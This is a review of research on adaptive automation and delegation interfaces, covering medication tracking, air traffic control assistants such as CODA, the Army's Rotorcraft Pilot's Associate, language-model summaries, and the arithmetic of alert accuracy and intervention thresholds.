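*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment outside expert work, using a home system that recognises medicines and records when people take them. One version asked the user to confirm each record, another made the record automatically and offered an undo button, and a third did everything automatically, with no routine way to undo. Of the 32 people who compared all three, 17 ranked the undo version first, 12 the confirming version and three the fully automatic one. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 4.31 with undo, 4.06 with confirmation and 3.22 with full automation.

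The fully automatic version also scored lowest for interruption, so people did not simply want the system that bothered them least. But unlike the undo version, it started the recognition itself and had no undo button, and the experiment can't show which difference put people off. Several older participants preferred full automation because poor memory, weak eyesight or shaking hands made confirmation a burden, so the effort of staying in control varies from person to person. The participants were also handling empty or placebo containers at no risk, so the experiment supports few conclusions about pilots or clinicians.

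### Delegation: calling a plan and setting limits

A *delegation interface* tries to give users control without making them specify every step. The best known is Playbook, which Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described in 2007. They took the idea from team sports, in which a captain calls a named play and the players, who have practised it, work out the details. A person in charge of several drones might call "search this area" and leave the routes to the software. They could also choose which drones to use, forbid flight over a town or draw one route by hand. The software fills in whatever the user leaves open and stays within the limits.

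This works only if the user and the software share a model of the task, including what each play involves. It also shifts effort to when the user calls the play. After that the software may do a great deal by itself, but the user has set its goal and knows roughly what to expect.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested a simple Playbook in 2005, using a simulated game of capture the flag with up to eight robots on each side. Plays raised the success rate and shortened the games when opponents switched unpredictably between attack and defence. Players did best when they could use both plays and manual steering, though this slightly increased their workload. In another experiment, more flexible interfaces helped people who directed four robots, but not people who directed eight. Flexibility has to be worth the attention it takes, and people directing eight robots may have had no attention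 left for it.

O'Hara and Higgins describe a related test by Shaw and colleagues (2010), in which students controlled three drones. Some had only manual control, some could also start automated scripts, and some could also choose full automation, which needed their approval before launching a weapon. Performance improved with more options. But Shaw and colleagues had no group with a fixed level of automation, so the improvement may have come from having automation at all rather than from being able to choose it. More options made no significant difference to how students dealt with events the automation could not handle. During these events, students took manual control of whatever was affected and gave the automation more of the remaining work.

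Professional controllers have also tried delegating flights to a computer. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) concerns the Maastricht centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. The centre is developing a shared airspace in which a computer would take full charge of simple flights and controllers would keep the complex ones. In an exploratory simulation, controllers were free to choose which flights to hand over, and they mostly ignored the software's suggestions.

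The suggestions may have been poor, since they followed rough rules that de Rooij later replaced. Most of the controllers rejected giving the computer a whole area of airspace. They preferred to divide flights by how much each one interacted with others. In a later, more realistic simulation, controllers again preferred this method to a simpler division by traffic flow, and it was slightly more efficient.

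Controllers also judged the complexity of individual flights. Their judgments differed, but they agreed on which flights were simplest and which were most complex. One rule for handing flights to the computer might therefore suit most controllers, even though they solve conflicts differently. But the computer must be able to give the same instructions as a controller and must know the agreements between neighbouring sectors. Otherwise its flights will conflict with the controller's, and neither the computer nor the controller will have full control of the solution.

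### CODA's three modes

A European project called CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant) combined several of these arrangements between September 2023 and February 2026. According to CORDIS's *COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant*, the aim was an assistant that could predict traffic, assess controllers' stress and attention, and judge whether they could cope with the work ahead. For the early design, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues assumed "for the time being" in *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)* that controllers could not override the system.

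The later design reversed that assumption. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe three modes. In *Manual* mode, the assistant monitors and provides information. In *Proactive-Light*, it recommends taking over a task and waits for the controller to agree. In *Proactive-Strong*, it takes over the task, notifies the controller and gives them a short time to veto the takeover. They chose three modes because more would be hard to keep track of, while two would leave no intermediate step between giving advice and acting.

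The assistant may take on only routine work, such as changing a transponder code (the number that identifies an aircraft on radar), assigning a standard arrival route or preparing to hand a flight to the next sector. The controller always remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart and for detecting and resolving conflicts. A speed change may qualify as routine if its purpose is to smooth the flow of traffic, but not if it is to keep two aircraft apart. The assistant must also leave alone any flight in a detected or suspected conflict.

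This boundary avoids most of the disagreements over conflict solutions that MUFASA and MAHALO studied. It also limits the assistant's possible benefit, because it may exclude the work that controllers find hardest.

### What makes CODA change mode

CODA uses three measures: the traffic, the number of tasks and the controller's mental state, which it infers from physiological and behavioural signals. Each has a current level *X*<sub>c</sub> and a predicted level *X*<sub>p</sub>, scored 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. The system combines them as

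*S* = *w*<sub>c</sub>*X*<sub>c</sub> + *w*<sub>p</sub>*X*<sub>p</sub>,

where the two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, traffic that is medium now and high in the forecast scores (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 3) = 2.5. The system then takes the highest of the three scores. If that stays above a threshold for long enough, the assistant moves up a mode. Separate thresholds govern the move back down, which keeps the mode from flickering when a score hovers near the line. The move to Proactive-Strong also requires a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state.

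The system uses the highest of its three scores, so one high score is enough to trigger a change. The assistant could therefore switch to its strongest mode because a controller seemed strained in light traffic. Veyrié and colleagues appear to intend a stricter rule, since the assistant in their worked example enters that mode only when the scores for traffic, tasks and mental state are all high. This matters because three former controllers told Marsman and colleagues that some stress makes them more efficient. Averaging the three scores, or requiring at least two to be high, would fit the example better.

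The rules also conflict when the mental-state estimate fails. One rule returns the assistant from Proactive-Light to Manual if the estimate is missing. Another moves it from Manual to Proactive-Light if traffic or task load is high enough, with or without an estimate. In heavy traffic with a faulty sensor, the assistant would switch back and forth between the two modes. Veyrié and colleagues allow for a fixed policy that holds it in one mode, which any working version would need.

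### The limits that controllers set

Veyrié and colleagues developed the design in three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024. The participants from outside the research team were three student controllers, two engineering students and eight instructors who each had more than 15 years' experience as a controller.

The controllers welcomed delegation of routine tasks but wanted what counted as routine to depend on context. For instance, whether holding an aircraft in a waiting pattern was critical depended on how many others were waiting. Veyrié and colleagues add that a controller may deliberately delay an instruction to keep open a choice about the order of aircraft. Software that treated the instruction as overdue and intervened would spoil the plan.

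The prototype allowed five seconds for a veto, which the controllers called "much too short". They thought ten seconds would be better and 15 better still, and they wanted to be able to take back a task at any time before the assistant had started it. MUFASA supports a longer limit, since its controllers took five or six seconds on average to answer advice. Conflict advice takes more thought than a routine task, but the MUFASA controllers had little else to do. A five-second limit would often run out while the controller was still reading.

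Controllers also wanted to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, because a change affects how they plan. One said that three minutes "becomes uncomfortable". This would be hard to provide, because the assistant would have to predict its own behaviour before many of the events that drive it had happened, and a preview that kept changing would itself surprise controllers.

They wanted short explanations of what each task label meant, what the assistant was doing and which flight it affected, with further detail available on request. A single fatigue warning was enough information about their own mental state. They did not want to lose time checking the assistant's work, and they advised using it in moderation so that controllers would keep their skills.

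The figures for the veto and the preview came from the last workshop, which only two controllers attended. These figures are good reasons to reject a five-second limit but a poor basis for setting a new one. Veyrié and colleagues present the workshops as a way to find requirements, not to test whether the design works.

### The simulation with four controllers

The project tested a working system in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes a realistic simulation in which four controllers spoke by radio to people playing the pilots. Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, fell in another and reached two sudden peaks in a third.

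For technical reasons, the prototype divided whole flights, rather than individual tasks, between the controller and a digital assistant. At the lower of its two levels of autonomy, the controller had to approve each flight the system proposed to hand over. At the higher level, the system assigned flights by itself and the controller could take them back. The simulation therefore tested the general idea of sharing work but not the three-mode design or its boundary around routine tasks.

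Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness (the controller's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts during peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes to the time it took to learn the system and the need to watch the aircraft the assistant was managing. Practice should reduce the effort of learning, but controllers will still have to supervise the assistant for as long as they are responsible for its flights.

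CODA's public announcement of its final results is more favourable, listing workload among the things that improved, along with stress and fatigue. Bonelli's statement that the change in workload was not significant is more specific and therefore safer to rely on.

Four people were too few to show whether the assistant changed workload. If it made no difference, and each person's score was equally likely to rise or fall, all four scores would still move in the same direction one time in eight (2 × 0.5<sup>4</sup> = 0.125). Researchers usually want that probability to be no more than one in 20. A test that also uses the size of each change can do only slightly better. In a standard paired *t*-test with four people, the average change has to be about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the individual changes to count as significant. The study could easily have missed a useful reduction in workload,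 or an increase.

Repeating the scenarios makes the results for these four controllers more precise but provides little evidence about other controllers. The same limit applies to the reported gains in vigilance and awareness. A larger trial would also need to compare the adaptive system with a fixed division of flights and with a division that controllers adjust themselves. Otherwise, even a clear benefit might come from the extra help rather than from the system's decisions about when to give it.

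## Inferring what the user is doing and choosing what to show

CODA changes mode according to how busy and strained the controller seems. Such measures can show that a person needs help, but not which page of information would help. Choosing the page requires knowing what the user is trying to do.

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate addressed this problem for helicopters with a crew of two. Each pilot had three screens, and each screen could show many pages. The helicopter carried advanced sensors, radios and targeting equipment, but each of these did a single job regardless of what the crew was trying to achieve. The associate, a layer of software above them, merged the sensor reports into one picture, assessed the battlefield and the state of the aircraft, and suggested routes, firing positions and other plans. Its Cockpit Information Manager, which Miller describes, chose what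 the crew saw.

### The task model

A *task model* is a stored description of the tasks users perform, what starts and ends each one, and what information each one needs. The associate's task model, called the task network, covered every task a crew could perform in the aircraft and alternative ways of doing it. Each mission had its own version of the network, which followed the mission plan.

A separate store, the context model, held the software's current information about the aircraft and its surroundings. Each task had conditions for starting and finishing, which could be events in the context model or actions by the pilots. The software checked these conditions continuously to keep an up-to-date list of the tasks that were finished, in progress or still to come.

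For each task, the knowledge base listed the information a pilot needed, in order of priority, and the ways to present it, such as a map symbol or a warning tone. It also recorded pilots' preferences, including where they expected each pop-up window to appear. Designers entered all this with a data-capture tool before the mission, so the software did not have to generate new displays during flight.

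This approach suits military flying, which has detailed procedures. Miller and Dorneich add that the task model helped not only the associate software but also the people building it. Engineers, designers and pilots could use the model as a common language, and it made the system cheaper to revise when tactics changed. But somebody has to write every entry, and the software can't support a task that nobody thought to include.

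### Inferring the crew's intent

Miller explains the system with a scenario that lasts about two minutes. A crew is performing "ingress", the task of flying towards an area it has orders to scout. The sensors detect an enemy that was not in the mission plan. This event automatically starts a task called "actions on contact", in which the crew manoeuvres to avoid detection, scans the area with its sensors and radios a short report.

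Sensors can be wrong, and they could not detect some threats, such as rifle fire. To cover these cases, the Crew Intent Estimator compared the pilots' behaviour with templates, which are stored patterns of actions that usually go with a particular plan. If the pilots turned evasively, swung a weapon round and started talking on the radio, the estimator could infer that they were reacting to a threat and start "actions on contact" itself.

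The estimator also checked whether the crew was still following the mission plan. If the pilots' actions fitted a different goal better, it changed the task network to match. In the scenario, it infers that the crew intends to fight and starts an "attack" task, which consists of choosing a firing position, choosing weapons, engaging the targets and assessing the damage. The crew then leaves the area.

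The same actions can serve different purposes, which limits how well any template can infer what a crew is trying to do. A crew may begin with the same sharp turn whether it plans to slip past an enemy or attack. Pilots in a two-seat helicopter resolve this uncertainty by talking. By one informal estimate, Apache crews spent nearly a third of their time telling each other what they were doing, what they planned to do and what they wanted the other to do.

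The designers gave the software a small part in that conversation through four lighted buttons on each pilot's instrument panel. Text on the buttons showed the inferred stage of the mission and the most important current task of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. A pilot who saw a wrong entry could press the button and select the correct entry. Earlier associate systems had no such direct way to see and correct the inference.

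### Choosing the pages, symbols, windows and map

Each change in the list of active tasks triggered a new calculation. The software was designed to consider first who should do each task. For the radio report, the pilots might have approved three arrangements in advance: the copilot writes it, the software writes it and the copilot approves it, or the software handles it alone. The software then matched the information needs of each task to the available screens and sounds, estimated how hard the crew would have to work, and scored the result. It spent any remaining time trying to improve on its first answer, then used the best layout it had found.

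During "actions on contact", the crew's three screens would usually show the sensor page, the map and the flight page, because the pilots needed to know about the threat and their room to manoeuvre. When the attack began, the weapons page might replace the copilot's flight page.

The map also changed. On the way in, it covered a wide area and showed routes, along with the lines and points that troops use to coordinate their movements. When the threat appeared, the software zoomed in and replaced most of these symbols with ones showing where the enemy was, how far its weapons could reach, and where it could see the helicopter from.

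The associate recommended a firing position and explained it in a pop-up window with scores on nine criteria. The window was large, and in its usual place at the lower right of the map it could cover the enemy the crew was about to engage. The software therefore looked for a place where the window would cover as little as possible while staying close to where pilots expected it. If the window had to cover something, it covered the least important symbols.

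### Scoring a layout

Moving the window solves one problem, but the pilot then has to find it. The Cockpit Information Manager allowed for this by recording every way in which a layout fell short, including breaking pilots' expectations, leaving out needed information and making the display unstable. Its scoring function combined penalties for these shortcomings with the workload estimate, so it traded off versions of adaptiveness, workload and unpredictability, the three quantities in Funk and Miller's model.

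The following example uses invented numbers to show how such a score can work. The attack is beginning, and the copilot needs both the map and the weapons page. The software can leave the map on the centre screen, where the copilot expects it, or move it to another screen where it is easier to compare with the weapons page.

| Invented score | Map stays in the centre | Map moves |
|---|---|---|
| Information needs met | +80 | +88 |
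| Estimated workload | −20 | −16 |
| Penalty for moving the map | 0 | −20 |
| Total | 60 | 52 |

Without the penalty, moving the map would score 72 and leaving it in the centre 60. The penalty keeps the map in place, as would any penalty above 12, so the choice depends on how harmful the designers think a surprise is. A large enough loss of information can still outweigh the penalty. If leaving the map in the centre hid an important threat, and this cut the information score from 80 to 60, the familiar layout would total only 40 and the map would move.

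Designers can also set the penalty too high. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested a toolbar that offered shortcuts to the buttons it predicted a person would need. People were much more satisfied when the toolbar was more predictable and when its predictions were more accurate. Accuracy had the larger effect on performance and on how much people used the toolbar, which surprised the researchers.

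That result suggests that better guesses are worth some unpredictability, but the original buttons stayed where they were, so people could ignore a bad guess and use the route they knew. A pilot whose flight page has just disappeared can't do that. Designers could get the benefit of good guesses at less risk by leaving the main pages alone and reserving one area of the screen for the software's choices.

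### The 1998 simulation

Eight Army pilots tested the associate in February and March 1998 in Boeing's full-mission simulator in Mesa, Arizona. They worked in four crews that trained and flew together, as they would in the field. Each pilot received about 14 hours of classroom teaching and 11 hours of simulator practice over two weeks.

Every crew flew half its missions with the associate and half without it. The missions without it used the same advanced sensors, radios and targeting equipment, so better hardware could not explain a difference in results. The order varied between crews so that practice would not favour either condition. There were 14 short scenarios of 20 to 50 minutes, each built to exercise a particular function, and four realistic missions of an hour or more in which crews chose their own tactics. People played the commanders, artillery and other helicopters.

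After the last full mission in each condition, the pilots filled in a questionnaire. The team had decided beforehand that a behaviour of the display needed an average rating of 3.5 out of 5 to pass. The pilots rated four behaviours directly, and three of them passed. The pass mark applied to two different measures, because the pilots rated page selection, symbol selection and window placement for usefulness, but rated map control for how well it kept them aware of the situation. With eight pilots, a one-point change in one pilot's rating moves the average by 0.125, which could decide a close result.

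Pilots said they overrode or corrected the display between "seldom" and "now and then". They corrected the choice of symbols least often. The team's list of improvements included more predictable window positions and finer control of the map.

The intent estimator received mixed but fairly good ratings. Asked how often the software started "actions on contact" when it should have, the pilots gave an average of 4.15, close to "frequently". Asked how often it did so when they meant to carry on past the threat, they gave an average of 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". These impressions can't be turned into error rates because nobody knows how many occasions each pilot had in mind. Some of the false starts came during deliberate attacks, when the crew was already dealing with the enemy in the way it had chosen.

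The four buttons that showed the inferred tasks scored between 4.0 and 4.4 for usefulness, with an average of 4.25, even though some pilots complained of too little training with them. Miller suggests that the buttons and the predictability of the display may have made the pilots more tolerant of mistakes. This is plausible, but the simulation could not test it because it had no version without the buttons.

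The clearest difference was in workload. The pilots rated it using NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire that scores mental effort, time pressure, frustration and other aspects of a task on scales of up to 100. Their average score was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. Time pressure fell from 62 to 46 and physical demand from 54 to 40. Frustration also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. With the associate, pilots rated themselves more than half a point more effective, on a five-point scale, at the main kinds of mission.

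The pilots could also turn off any of the display behaviours, before or during a mission. All eight left everything on throughout their full missions. This is better evidence of acceptance than a rating, since it records what the pilots did, but it is still not strong. They knew they were there to evaluate the system, and people often leave settings alone, as Oppermann found.

### What the simulation left open

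The team had implemented intent estimation for only one task, "actions on contact". The later step in Miller's scenario, where the software infers that the crew wants to attack, was therefore designed but not tested. Recognising one plan is also much easier than choosing among dozens, because there are fewer ways to be wrong. The team also lacked the time and money to implement the allocation of tasks between pilots and software, which might have met more resistance than changes to a screen.

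The comparison can't show how much of the lower workload came from the associate managing the displays. The associate also merged sensor data and recommended routes and firing positions, and the crews had none of this help in the other condition. Testing a version with the planning aids but a fixed display would have separated the two effects.

The statistics treat the eight pilots as independent cases, but they flew in four crews of two, and both members of a crew flew the same missions and shared the same luck. Miller also worked for Honeywell, one of the companies that built the system, and reported the ratings while the team was still analysing the performance measurements. Trained pilots found the associate useful in a demanding simulation, but their ratings do not establish whether crews who used it found more targets or survived more often.

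### The flight tests

The associate first flew in an Apache in October 1998. In July 1999, Boeing (1999) announced that the prototype had flown for more than 90 hours and would fly for about 50 more. Boeing said the technology would need further tests before the Army could field it. That October, Boeing (1999) reported that two months of tests at the Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona had ended after more than 91 successful flights. The software could start "actions on contact", and the pilot could accept or reject anything it suggested.

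The Pilot's Associate had run on computers too slow for real flight, but these flights showed that by 1999 an associate could run aboard a working helicopter. At least 44 of the flights that summer were demonstrations. Boeing's announcements give no figures for workload, overrides or wrong inferences, so they add little to what the simulation showed about acceptance.

Lopez reported in *Flight International* that the Army intended to fit the associate to a later batch of upgraded Apaches from 2007. This shows that the programme's managers thought the system worth buying, but not whether crews would have relied on it in service.

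### Other triggers for adaptation

A task model is one of several ways to decide when a display should change. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) groups the possible triggers by whether the information comes from the user, the machine, the environment, the task, or the time and place. The table sorts common triggers by what the software measures, because that largely determines how each one fails.

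| Trigger | Example | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Events and stages of work | An airliner holds back minor warnings during take-off | The sensors miss the event, or this user does not need help with it |
| Measured performance | The software takes over a task when the user's errors increase | Help comes late, and extra effort can hide the problem until performance collapses |
| A model of workload | The software adds up the known demands of the current tasks | It describes a typical user and misses fatigue or unusual skill |
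| Brain and heart signals | The software holds back messages when the readings suggest overload | The signals are noisy, and strain may be a normal part of the task |
| Quality of decisions | The software steps in when a choice looks worse than its own solution | It mistakes a different aim for a bad decision |

Events are the easiest trigger for users to learn, because they can usually see the event too. But an event has the same effect regardless of who is using the system. An experienced crew and an exhausted one would receive the same new page when a threat appeared.

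Signals from the body could tell those crews apart. Feigh and colleagues describe the Communications Scheduler, an experimental system that estimated soldiers' workload from such signals. When the estimate was high, it sorted incoming messages and held back the less important ones until the soldier had time to ask for them. This is a good use for an uncertain estimate, as long as the sorting is reliable, because a wrong guess only delays a minor message.

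Sensors on the scalp pick up very weak signals that movement and electrical noise can swamp. For many years they were also too cumbersome to wear outside a laboratory, and engineers had to keep retuning the software for each person. Better sensors have eased some of these problems, but a good reading can still be ambiguous. Miller and Dorneich point out that some tasks naturally involve agitation and hard thinking. A pilot concentrating intensely on a landing may be doing exactly what the task requires, and a system that responds by rearranging the screen would make the landing harder.

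Combining signals with knowledge of the task reduces this ambiguity. Feigh and colleagues cite a model that used both to predict when people could be interrupted, and its predictions matched people's own reports 78% of the time. That may be accurate enough for timing routine messages, but it would be too unreliable for deciding when to remove a flight instrument from the display.

The quality of a user's decisions is the most direct evidence that the user needs help, but the software needs a standard for judging those decisions. This works well where the rules are clear, as when an instruction would put two aircraft on a collision course. It is less reliable elsewhere because users differ in style, as MUFASA found among air traffic controllers. A program designed to favor short routes may rate a controller as inefficient for leaving extra room between two aircraft. If it then offers more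 and more help, it is treating a disagreement as a lapse.

The triggers err in different ways, so using two together can help. Software might require both a demanding task and signs of strain before it removes something from the screen. This reduces unnecessary changes, but help may not arrive if either trigger misses its cue. Requiring both makes sense when a wrong change would do more harm than a late one.

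### Keeping the display steady

Feigh and colleagues note that designers have paid more attention to when an adaptation should start than to how long it should last and when it should end. The ending matters just as much, since pilots have had accidents after an autopilot disconnected unexpectedly.

The simplest fault is flicker. The usual fix, which CODA's design includes, is *hysteresis*, which means setting a higher threshold for starting a change than for ending it.

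Hysteresis may not stop the help from repeatedly switching on and off, because the help changes the workload that the system measures. In an invented example, a task produces a workload score of 75, and help reduces it by 25. The help starts when the score reaches 70 and stops when it drops below 60. As soon as the help starts, the score falls to 50 and the help stops. The score then returns to 75 and the help starts again, although the work has not changed.

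The thresholds must therefore be further apart than the effect of the help. If help starts at *H* and reduces the score by *d*, it should end only below *L*, where

*L* ≤ *H* − *d*.

In the example, *L* should be 45 or lower. A score of 45 with help corresponds to 70 without it, so the system gives work back only when the user should be able to manage it. The drawback is that help lasts longer, including at times when some users could do without it. In practice, *d* varies between people and between tasks, so the gap needs a margin.

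Miller and Dorneich describe the same danger in systems that rely on brain signals. The signals may indicate calm because the automation is doing most of the work, and a system that treats calm as spare capacity could give the user a task that is too hard. They propose monitoring the task as well as the person. A display for an engine fire can then stay up until the fire is out, even if the pilot becomes calm sooner.

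The Cockpit Information Manager could avoid some flicker because its scoring penalized unstable displays, so a new layout had to be enough of an improvement to justify the change. Miller reports that the software recalculated the layout whenever the active tasks changed, but the crew saw a difference only occasionally.

### When the crew leaves the plan

A written task model works best when events stay close to what its designers expected. Künzel and Schulte (2023) observe in *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* that assistants often depend on a plan made in advance and can no longer help when an unexpected change makes that plan useless. This weakness matters because pilots most need help during unexpected changes.

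They propose to replace stored templates with a method called plan recognition as planning. The software has a description of the actions available to a pilot and what each one achieves. For each goal the pilot might have, it works out a sensible series of actions, then checks which series looks most like what the pilot is doing. The engineers still have to describe the possible goals and actions, but they no longer have to write down every way of reaching each goal.

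The method can also express doubt. A template either matches or does not, while a probabilistic system can hold several explanations at once and revise them as evidence comes in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crew is reacting to an unseen threat in 10% of comparable moments and flying normally in the other 90%. A sharp turn occurs in 60% of the moments with a threat and 5% of those without one. After the turn, the probability of a threat is

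(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57.

This is too uncertain to justify clearing the navigation symbols from the map. If the crew then swings a weapon round, which happens in 50% of the moments with a threat and 5% of the others, the probability of a threat rises to about 0.93, assuming the turn and the weapon movement are otherwise unrelated. The software could wait for this second sign before changing the display, or show a small prompt after the first.

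Künzel and Schulte extend the idea to problems in which the software has incomplete information about the state of the world and how the mission will develop. They presented a concept and left experiments with pilots for later. The approach depends on pilots behaving roughly as the software's planner would, but experts often have reasons to act differently that the planner doesn't account for. For example, a crew might take a longer route because it knows that the valley ahead fills with fog, and the software could classify the detour as a change of goal.

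### Learning from users

Another way to avoid writing everything by hand is to have software learn from recordings of users at work. Miller and Dorneich mention an early attempt, a 1992 project that learned new plans, and the information pilots needed for them, from examples of pilots' behaviour. They add that few associate programmes could afford to include learning. They also suggest that software could adapt to its user by recording which of its changes the user accepts and rejects.

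In a cockpit or control room, a learned model that chooses among existing pages can pick up patterns that designers missed, while users still see only displays they know. But it needs plenty of examples, and MAHALO could not collect enough from each controller even for routine conflicts. Emergencies, when a good display matters most, are rarer still, so the model may have the fewest examples of them.

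Acceptance is also an unreliable training signal, because users sometimes accept advice they disagree with, as two of the Swedish controllers did. A system trained on such records would treat that advice as successful and repeat it. Users' corrections are more informative because they show what the user wanted instead.

### Displays and summaries from language models

Language models learn from very large amounts of text, so they can use material that doesn't fit into a task model's lists, such as a radio conversation or a doctor's notes. Their most common use in expert work is summarising. Software selects what to leave out of a summary, as it does when it rearranges a screen, though summarising may look less intrusive.

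For a 2025 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, had a language model write accounts of 100 hospital stays from the patients' records. They asked 22 physicians to compare these with accounts by the patients' own doctors, without telling them which was which. The physicians rated the two about equal in overall quality, at 3.67 out of 5 for the model and 3.77 for the doctors. The model's accounts were more concise and coherent, but they were less complete and contained more errors, an average of 2.9 compared with 1.8.

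Newer models may well do better than the one in that study, which the researchers evaluated in mid-2024. The pattern still shows why a good overall rating is not enough. Readers can judge a summary's clarity by reading it, but to notice a missing drug allergy they have to go back to the record, which the summary was meant to save them from doing. The Cockpit Information Manager could also leave things out, but engineers could check a layout against its list of what each task required.

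Language models can also build the display. In November 2025, Google introduced a feature in which its Gemini model designs and programs a new interactive page to answer a user's question. In Google's tests, which ignored how long the pages took to produce, people strongly preferred them to ordinary text answers and liked them nearly as much as pages built by human experts. Google acknowledged that a page could take a minute or more to appear and sometimes contained mistakes.

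For someone planning a holiday or studying biology, a page made to order is a clear improvement, and it can answer a question nobody foresaw. In Miller's scenario, a minute's delay would take up half the time between a quiet approach and the end of an attack. Faster models will shorten the delay, but Miller's objection to composing a new interface for each situation will still apply. Crews have to read each new page before they can use it, and instructors and safety inspectors cannot examine every version beforehand.

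A written task model therefore still has advantages that better language models do not automatically provide. Users can learn its rules, engineers can trace a wrong display to a particular entry, and the same situation produces the same screen. However, it takes work to write and does not cover anything its designers did not foresee. A language model has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

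A language model and a task model can be combined so that each does what it does well. The language model could read the radio messages or clinical notes and suggest which task, from a fixed list, the user is doing. The task model would then specify what information the user needs and supply the familiar layout. It could also help check summaries. If a nurse is preparing to transfer a patient, the task model would list items such as allergies and current medicines, and ordinary software would confirm that the summary covers each one or else show the original entry.

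This arrangement would catch many omissions, but it depends on identifying the right task. If the language model infers that the nurse is sending the patient home when the patient is going to intensive care, the software will check the summary against the wrong list and find nothing missing. The nurse would need to see which task the software had chosen and be able to change it, as the helicopter pilots could with their four buttons.

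## Working out how correct the system must be

A nurse can correct software that has picked the wrong task, but is unlikely to tolerate doing so every few minutes. Designers therefore have to decide how often the software may be wrong. They cannot rely on overall accuracy alone, because users see only the alerts and page changes, and most of those can be wrong even when the software is right about nearly every case it examines.

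### Alerts about rare events

Suppose software looks for a dangerous event that occurs in 1 case out of 1,000. It detects 95% of these events and raises a false alarm in 2% of ordinary cases. Over 100,000 cases, it would on average detect 95 events, miss 5, and raise 1,998 false alarms.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alert | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
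| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The software is right in 97,997 cases, so its developers can truthfully report 98% accuracy. But only 95 of its 2,093 alerts, about 4.5%, are warranted, so its users get 21 wrong alerts for every right one.

The share of alerts that are warranted is the *positive predictive value*. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the event occurs (the *base rate*), *d* the share of events that the software detects, and *f* the share of ordinary cases that set off an alarm. Warranted alerts then make up *pd* of all cases and false alarms make up (1 − *p*)*f*, so

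positive predictive value = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.01998) ≈ 0.045.

Better detection hardly helps, because even if the software caught every event, only 4.8% of its alerts would be warranted. Fewer false alarms would help much more, but the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to just under 0.1% to make half the alerts warranted. They could also raise the base rate by switching the alert on only when the event is fairly likely. With the same detector, 71% of alerts would be warranted if a task model confined the alert to a stage of work in which the event occurs in 1 case out of 20.

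That figure assumes the detector works as well in the risky stage as elsewhere, but it may not, because ordinary cases there look more like dangerous ones. The formula also assumes that the developers measured both rates on cases like those users will meet, and that each case is independent of the others. Software that checks once a second makes 3,600 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 2% per check means 72 false readings an hour. False readings tend to come in consecutive checks, so in practice the user would get fewer but longer alarms.

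Users also judge an alert on a small sample. If 4.5% of alerts are true, there is a 40% chance that the first 20 will all be false. A user who stopped relying on the alert at that point would be acting reasonably, even though the software catches 19 events out of 20.

### Several parts that must all be right

An adaptive display can also go wrong at several points. Software like the Army's helicopter associate has to read the situation correctly, recognise the task, know what information the task needs, choose a suitable layout and change the screen at the right time. If each of these five components is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 77% of the time. The crew will then find a fault in nearly one change out of four, even though each component scores 95% when engineers test it separately.

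Whether the errors are independent matters less here than it may seem. The display would be right 95% of the time if all the errors fell in the same difficult cases, and 75% of the time if no two ever coincided. The assumption that every error spoils the result is more doubtful, because one component of the helicopter associate sometimes made up for another. For example, the associate could use the pilots' actions to recognise a threat that the sensors had missed.

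For the whole chain to be right 95% of the time, each component would have to be right about 99% of the time, which means removing four fifths of its errors. Letting the user confirm the task is easier, but even if the user never makes a mistake, the other four components are all correct only 81% of the time.

### When to act on an uncertain guess

Software can avoid some mistakes by acting only when it is confident enough. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz worked out how confident that should be, using the example of LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut used that estimate to choose whether to do nothing, ask the person, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

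Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes: acting or not acting, when the user does or does not want the help. The decision depends on two differences between these values. Let *g* be what the user gains from a right intervention, compared with doing nothing, and *c* what a wrong one costs. With probability *p* that the user wants the help, acting is worthwhile if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

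*p* > *c* / (*c* + *g*).

If a right intervention gains the user 4 and a wrong one loses 12, the threshold is 12 / 16 = 0.75. The chain of five components is right 77% of the time, just above the threshold. On average, each intervention would gain the user about 0.4, a tenth of the gain from a right one.

The rule also means that an alert with a low positive predictive value can be worth giving. If an alert is right 4.5% of the time, the benefit of a correct alert must be more than 21 times the harm of a false one. A collision warning could easily meet that standard, but a reminder to file a form could not.

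The rule works only if the software's probabilities are accurate, so that users want help in 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8. The benefits and harms also have to be measured on one scale, and they change with circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, while a rushed user loses more by going without help, which lowers it. A pilot in an emergency is usually both rushed and concentrating hard, so the rule doesn't determine in general whether software should step in more or less readily at busy times.

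A user who has just received a bad intervention may ignore or switch off the good ones that follow, which the simple version of the rule also leaves out. If that lost help is worth another 8, the total loss from a wrong intervention is 20 and the threshold rises to 0.83.

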